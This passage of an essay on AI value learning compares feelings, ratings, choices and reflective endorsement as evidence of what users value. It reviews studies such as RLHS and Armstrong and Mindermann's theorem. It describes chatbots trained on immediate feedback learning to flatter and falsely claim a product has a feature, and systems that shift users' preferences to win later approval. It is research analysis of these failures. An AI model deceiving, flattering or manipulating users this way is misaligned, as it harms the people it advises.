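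The numbers are too small to show how common this is. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and if the five scales were independent, there was about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was not significant, probably because a few people made most of them. More than two-thirds of the conversations BITE recorded concerned homework. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Being asked twice may itself make people more critical, since one participant said the repeated questions had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed.

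Even so, the method collects evidence that a thumbs-up doesn't provide. It is slow and takes effort, which is one reason some researchers have tried simulating the consequences for the person instead.

### When people misjudge their own reasons

If immediate reactions can mislead, a company might instead ask people what they want in general and design the product accordingly. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that such answers can also mislead. They wrote 16 imaginary situations in which a project manager has to answer an email, varying its urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who often handle email at work made 750 choices between pairs of situations, each time picking the one where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Afterwards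 they ranked the four factors by importance.

On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had no relation to their choices. Only the effort of writing the reply was clearly related to them, with a correlation of 0.60. The researchers then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule based on the rankings was right 57.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one that ignored the rankings and gave all four factors equal weight, which was right 58.9 per cent of the time. A rule based on the choices themselves was right 61.3 per cent of the time.

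This usefully challenges the idea that stated views are always the better signal, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Urgency and effort nearly tied in the rankings, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, yet the rule based on rankings gave urgency a weight of 40 per cent and effort only 30. The rule based on choices had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it was tested on. The situations were also hypothetical, and someone facing a real deadline might care more about urgency than someone reading about one.

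People also gave a short reason for each choice as they made it. Urgency came up in 20 per cent of these reasons and in 66 per cent of the comments people wrote at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. But the final comments were also longer and mentioned nearly three themes each, compared with about one in each earlier reason. This difference alone would account for most of the increase.

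The study compared two kinds of considered answer and did not measure what anyone felt. Participants were consistent enough about which emails they wanted help with, but less accurate about why. They resemble the students who rated jam sensibly until they had to analyse their reasons. A designer can avoid much of the problem by showing people particular emails and asking whether they want help with each, instead of asking for a general rule.

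## Which signal an AI value learner should rely on

An AI value learner could rely on four signals: momentary feeling, remembered evaluation, choice and reflective endorsement. For example, a company whose AI drafts emails could record how someone feels while reading a draft, ask that evening how helpful it was, count how many drafts the person sends, or ask for a judgment after the person has seen the recipient's reply and had time to think.

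### The case for each signal

Momentary emotional reactions are the best evidence of how an experience feels, which is sometimes nearly all that matters. A robot running a toddler's bath should stop adding hot water when the child cries, because the child can't give a considered opinion and wouldn't want the pain even if they could reflect on it. Reactions can also reveal harm that leaves no memory, such as the shocks an amnesiac gets from a toaster.

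Remembered evaluation covers a whole episode and can include what it meant to the person. It predicted better than momentary ratings whether people wanted to repeat a holiday or returned for a colonoscopy. Its main weakness is duration neglect, which means that people give little weight to how long the episode lasted.

Economists have traditionally preferred choices as evidence of what people value. A choice can reflect everything a person cares about, including other people, as when medical students gave weight to their partners' wishes. People often have to give something up when they choose, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Acting on a person's choices also respects their right to run their own life. The case for relying on choices is weakest when the person is misinformed or craving a cigarette.

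Reflective endorsement corrects for some of these problems by definition. The man who thanked a chatbot for confirming that his neighbours were spying on him would presumably withdraw his thanks if he learned that they weren't. But a company can seldom observe this kind of approval. It usually has to predict what someone would think if they knew more from feelings, memories, choices and conversations. Reflective endorsement is therefore easier to defend as a value learner's target than as a signal it can collect.

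### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies distinguish what users want now from what serves them over time. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its chatbot to have. They ask Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices.

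Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Many people who ask for code have no wish to learn to write it themselves, but the same help could be a disservice to someone who has said they want to become a better programmer. Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. These aims can conflict, because a model that looks beyond a request has to rely more on its own guess about the person. That guess is fairly safe when someone has stated an ambition, as the programmer has, but many users never do.

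A few months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It was also working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as a sign of usefulness, although people also return out of habit or loneliness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which still requires someone to decide which time is beneficial.

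The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

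Neither company says its models should maximise pleasant feelings. However, both are describing intended behaviour, and they acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way. A company that wants to serve people's lasting interests also needs evidence of what those interests are.

### Treating every signal as evidence

A value learner can use many signals instead of relying on one. It can keep an estimate of what a person values and revise it after each signal, giving more weight to signals that would be unlikely if the estimate were right.

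In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people already treat their own feelings as evidence about their values. They start from the common experience of getting something and finding that one didn't want it after all. People who describe this experience are describing a mistaken belief, so they must have beliefs about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are the evidence for these beliefs. They distinguish a person's values from the rewards, and also from stated preferences, choices and momentary bliss, which they consider useful but fallible proxies.

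Their example is a diner who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Then someone explains that escamoles are ant larvae, and the diner pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Someone else mentions that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no feeling, but the diner already values health and so thinks better of the dish again. Finally, the diner reflects that they automatically feel disgusted at the thought of any insect in their mouth. The disgust therefore reveals little about whether they value this food, so they partly reverse the drop in their opinion that it caused.

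Statisticians call the last step "explaining away." Once a known cause accounts for a signal, the signal is weaker evidence for any other cause. Schwarz and Clore's students reasoned this way when they blamed the soundproofed room for their bad mood.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the diner values escamoles and that they don't, and then sees them grimace. If the probability of a grimace is 0.3 when a person values the food and 0.7 when they don't, the observer's new belief is

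(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

If the observer knows that the diner has an aversion to insects, the probability of a grimace is 0.9 whether or not the diner values the food, so the observer's belief that the diner values it stays at 0.5. If the observer thinks there is only an even chance that the diner has this aversion, the probability of a grimace averages 0.6 if the diner values the food and 0.8 if not, and the belief falls to about 0.43.

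Because of the aversion, the observer can't tell from the grimace whether the diner likes the dish. To conclude that they do, the observer needs other evidence, such as the diner's enjoyment before they knew what they were eating. The observer also needs a reason besides the grimace to believe in the aversion. Otherwise they could explain away any inconvenient reaction, as when a company attributes every complaint about its new app to users' dislike of change.

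A more difficult case is a sadist who feels pleasure when he hurts people but rejects the pleasure and avoids hurting anyone. If reward is evidence of values, his pleasure seems to show that he values cruelty. He could discount the pleasure by reasoning that his brain would produce it whatever he valued, but this only returns him to what he believed about his values before he felt it. To conclude that he values kindness, he needs further evidence, such as guilt or delight in other people's happiness. If he felt neither and avoided cruelty only because he judged it wrong, the proposal would have trouble explaining how he knew what he valued.

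It is also unclear why an innate response can't be a value. A parent's love for a newborn presumably has innate causes too, and few people would discount it for that reason. The obvious difference is that the parent endorses the love, while the sadist rejects the pleasure. If that difference decides which responses count as values, the observer is relying on endorsement as well as reward.

Wentworth and Lorell return to unreliable rewards in a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers blame the television and don't think the object on the screen has changed. Similarly, a person who feels a rush from a drug can blame the drug and needn't conclude that their values have changed. They think a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values summarises the person's rewards more compactly than a list of separate reactions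 would. They acknowledge that people's rewards might not fit this description.

Readers' comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* raise cases that are still open to interpretation. One reader points out that some people regard their desire for a drug as their own and say they love the drug. Another mentions rats that dislike salt until their bodies run short of it, then find it rewarding. The rats may have changed their values, or they may have valued a stable balance of salt all along. Under the first interpretation, a machine looking after the rats would give them salt on request, but under the second it would check what their bodies needed.

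### When more reports don't help

Combining signals helps most when they have different errors. A simple model divides each report into three parts:

report = value + bias + noise

Noise varies from one report to the next, so it shrinks as a learner averages more reports. Bias is the same in every report about a particular thing, like the extra points that a chatbot earns each time it flatters someone. If the two are unrelated, the average of n reports has this error variance, which is the typical squared distance from the true value:

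error variance = bias variance + noise variance / n

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bias variance is 1 and the noise variance is 9. One report then has an error variance of 10, and the average of a hundred reports has an error variance of 1 + 9/100 = 1.09. A single delayed judgement with an error variance of 0.8 is more accurate than the average of any number of reports, because averaging never brings the error variance below 1.

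Under this formula, delayed judgements aren't always more accurate. If the bias variance were 0.5, the hundred reports would have an error variance of 0.59 and would be more accurate than the delayed judgement. Even with the original figures, the reports are worth keeping, because the best weighted average of the two signals has an error variance of about 0.46 if their errors are unrelated. The benefit will be smaller if people base the delayed judgement on what they remember feeling, since the two signals will then share some of their errors.

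A bias doesn't distort a comparison if it is the same for everything compared. If people rate every chatbot half a point too high, the best one still comes first. Flattery is a problem because it raises the ratings of some replies and not others. Training on the ratings makes the problem worse because it reinforces highly rated replies, including those that flatter.

### Rating advice after the consequences

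People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so their ratings depend on a prediction that the adviser can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this source of bias. They compare two quantities:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

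Suppose a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen, but no television on sale has one. A chatbot falsely says that a particular television does, and the shopper is 90 per cent sure it is right. If a suitable television is worth +1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot were honest, the shopper would buy nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. A chatbot will therefore lie if it learns from foresight value, but not if it learns from hindsight value.

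Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly or prefer to others. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the feedback. A language model serving as a world model simulates the outcome of the user's decision, and the evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation.

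They tested it on chatbots that advised users about restaurants, online courses and products in an online shop. In each setting, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the user had to ask about them. A larger language model played the user during training. The researchers scored a decision as 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacked a required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid.

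When one chatbot in the shop was trained on immediate feedback, its users' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their actual utility averaged −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training with hindsight improved utility.

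The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. With a smaller and weaker world model, utility in the shop was still 0.12. The world model makes its prediction without seeing what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by misleading them. Errors in the prediction could still distort the training. If a world model wrongly predicted that cheap televisions last for decades, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

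Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
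| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is strong evidence that people judge advice better once they know its results. But the researchers had told participants what to look for, so the study measured only whether people got what they had asked for, which may not be what they valued. The participants also learned the outcome within minutes.

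Slow consequences are harder to capture. Liang and colleagues prove that comparisons made in hindsight approach the true comparison as the simulated future gets longer, but the length required depends on how much weight later events get. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, events beyond a 50-step simulation can account for at most 0.5 per cent of the largest possible difference between two options, but at 99 per cent they can account for up to 60 per cent. A short simulation could therefore help a parent choose a television but would miss much of what matters about the evenings with their child.

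### What behaviour can't settle

In the shop, the researchers knew which purchases were mistakes because they had assigned each user a requirement. A value learner in someone's home has to infer both what the person wants and which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both.

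They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Their behaviour in every situation is the policy π:

π = p(R)

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. The table applies this to the parent who turns down drinks to be home by six.

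| What the parent wants | How the parent chooses |
|---|---|
| Evenings with the child, among other things | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | Goes home regardless of any wants |
| Exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly |
| The reverse of what they do at each moment | Picks the worst option every time |

All four explanations fit the parent's behaviour equally well. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the parent would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, a learner that acts on one explanation can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

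It would be natural to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. Simplicity can't even distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

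−p(−R) = p(R)

A person's behavior would be the same if both their desires and their way of choosing were reversed, and a program needs only a few more symbols to reverse both. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic explanation of behavior is more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify the strength of every bias.

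No sensible person thinks that the parent hates these evenings and always picks what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that people share normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A value learner needs some of these assumptions too and can't get them from observation alone.

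This means that choices lack their supposed advantage of revealing preferences without interpretation. An economist who infers preferences from choices assumes that people choose well, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Ratings and grimaces are also behavior, so they need interpretation too. The observer who discounted the diner's disgust had to assume that an aversion to insects was a bias and not a value.

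Even given the theorem, some assumptions are more reasonable than others. A learner could sensibly assume that people usually want to avoid pain, or that someone who returns a television after discovering that it lacks an 8K screen made a mistake in buying it. But the data alone can't justify its choice of signal. Developers should therefore state their assumptions so that other people can dispute them.

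A learner might avoid some of this difficulty by asking people which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is enough, because people overlook their own biases and even the order of the questions can change their answers.

### When reflection misleads

Reflective endorsement can turn into rationalisation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people who had chosen between two options later valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. If an AI recommends a career to someone undecided and asks a year later whether they are glad they took it, they may approve partly because they took it.

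An AI can also change the standards by which people judge it. According to an analysis by Carroll and colleagues, which Kanwal and Tran describe, methods that learn from demonstrations favour what people wanted at the start, recommender systems favour immediate engagement, and RLHF favours evaluations after an interaction. A system that learns from later evaluations can succeed either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. For example, a news app might recommend more and more partisan videos until a moderate user becomes partisan and is sincerely glad to have seen them. A year earlier, this prospect would have dismayed the same user.

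Kanwal and Tran express reflective endorsement as a limit on regret:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is what the person prefers at that time. D measures how strongly the person would then prefer a different course of events, and ε is the most regret the designers will accept. The result depends on the choice of T. After turning down a promotion, the parent might regret it when the child is a sullen fifteen-year-old and be glad of it when the child is thirty. The later judgment draws on more experience, but the parent may also have forgotten how much the family needed the money.

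To prevent manipulation, Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. They would also forbid it to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and require it to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The news app would probably break the first rule, but so might a good treatment for addiction, and Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline there. A stricter rule would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences a person might come to have. Under that rule, the system would probably do nothing most of the time. Kanwal and Tran haven't yet tested their framework, and it leaves open how to measure regret or a shift in preferences.

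These are good reasons not to treat reflective endorsement as infallible, but they don't make the other signals safer. A system that can change someone's considered opinions can probably change their mood or their clicks more easily. Other people can also test a considered opinion. Suppose the household robot has to decide whether to protect the parent's evenings with the child. A friend could ask the parent before the robot has offered any advice, ask again after a good night's sleep, and present the best case for taking the promotion. If the parent still says that the evenings matter more, the robot has good evidence that they do. The evidence would be much weaker if the parent said so only after weeks of the robot's encouragement.
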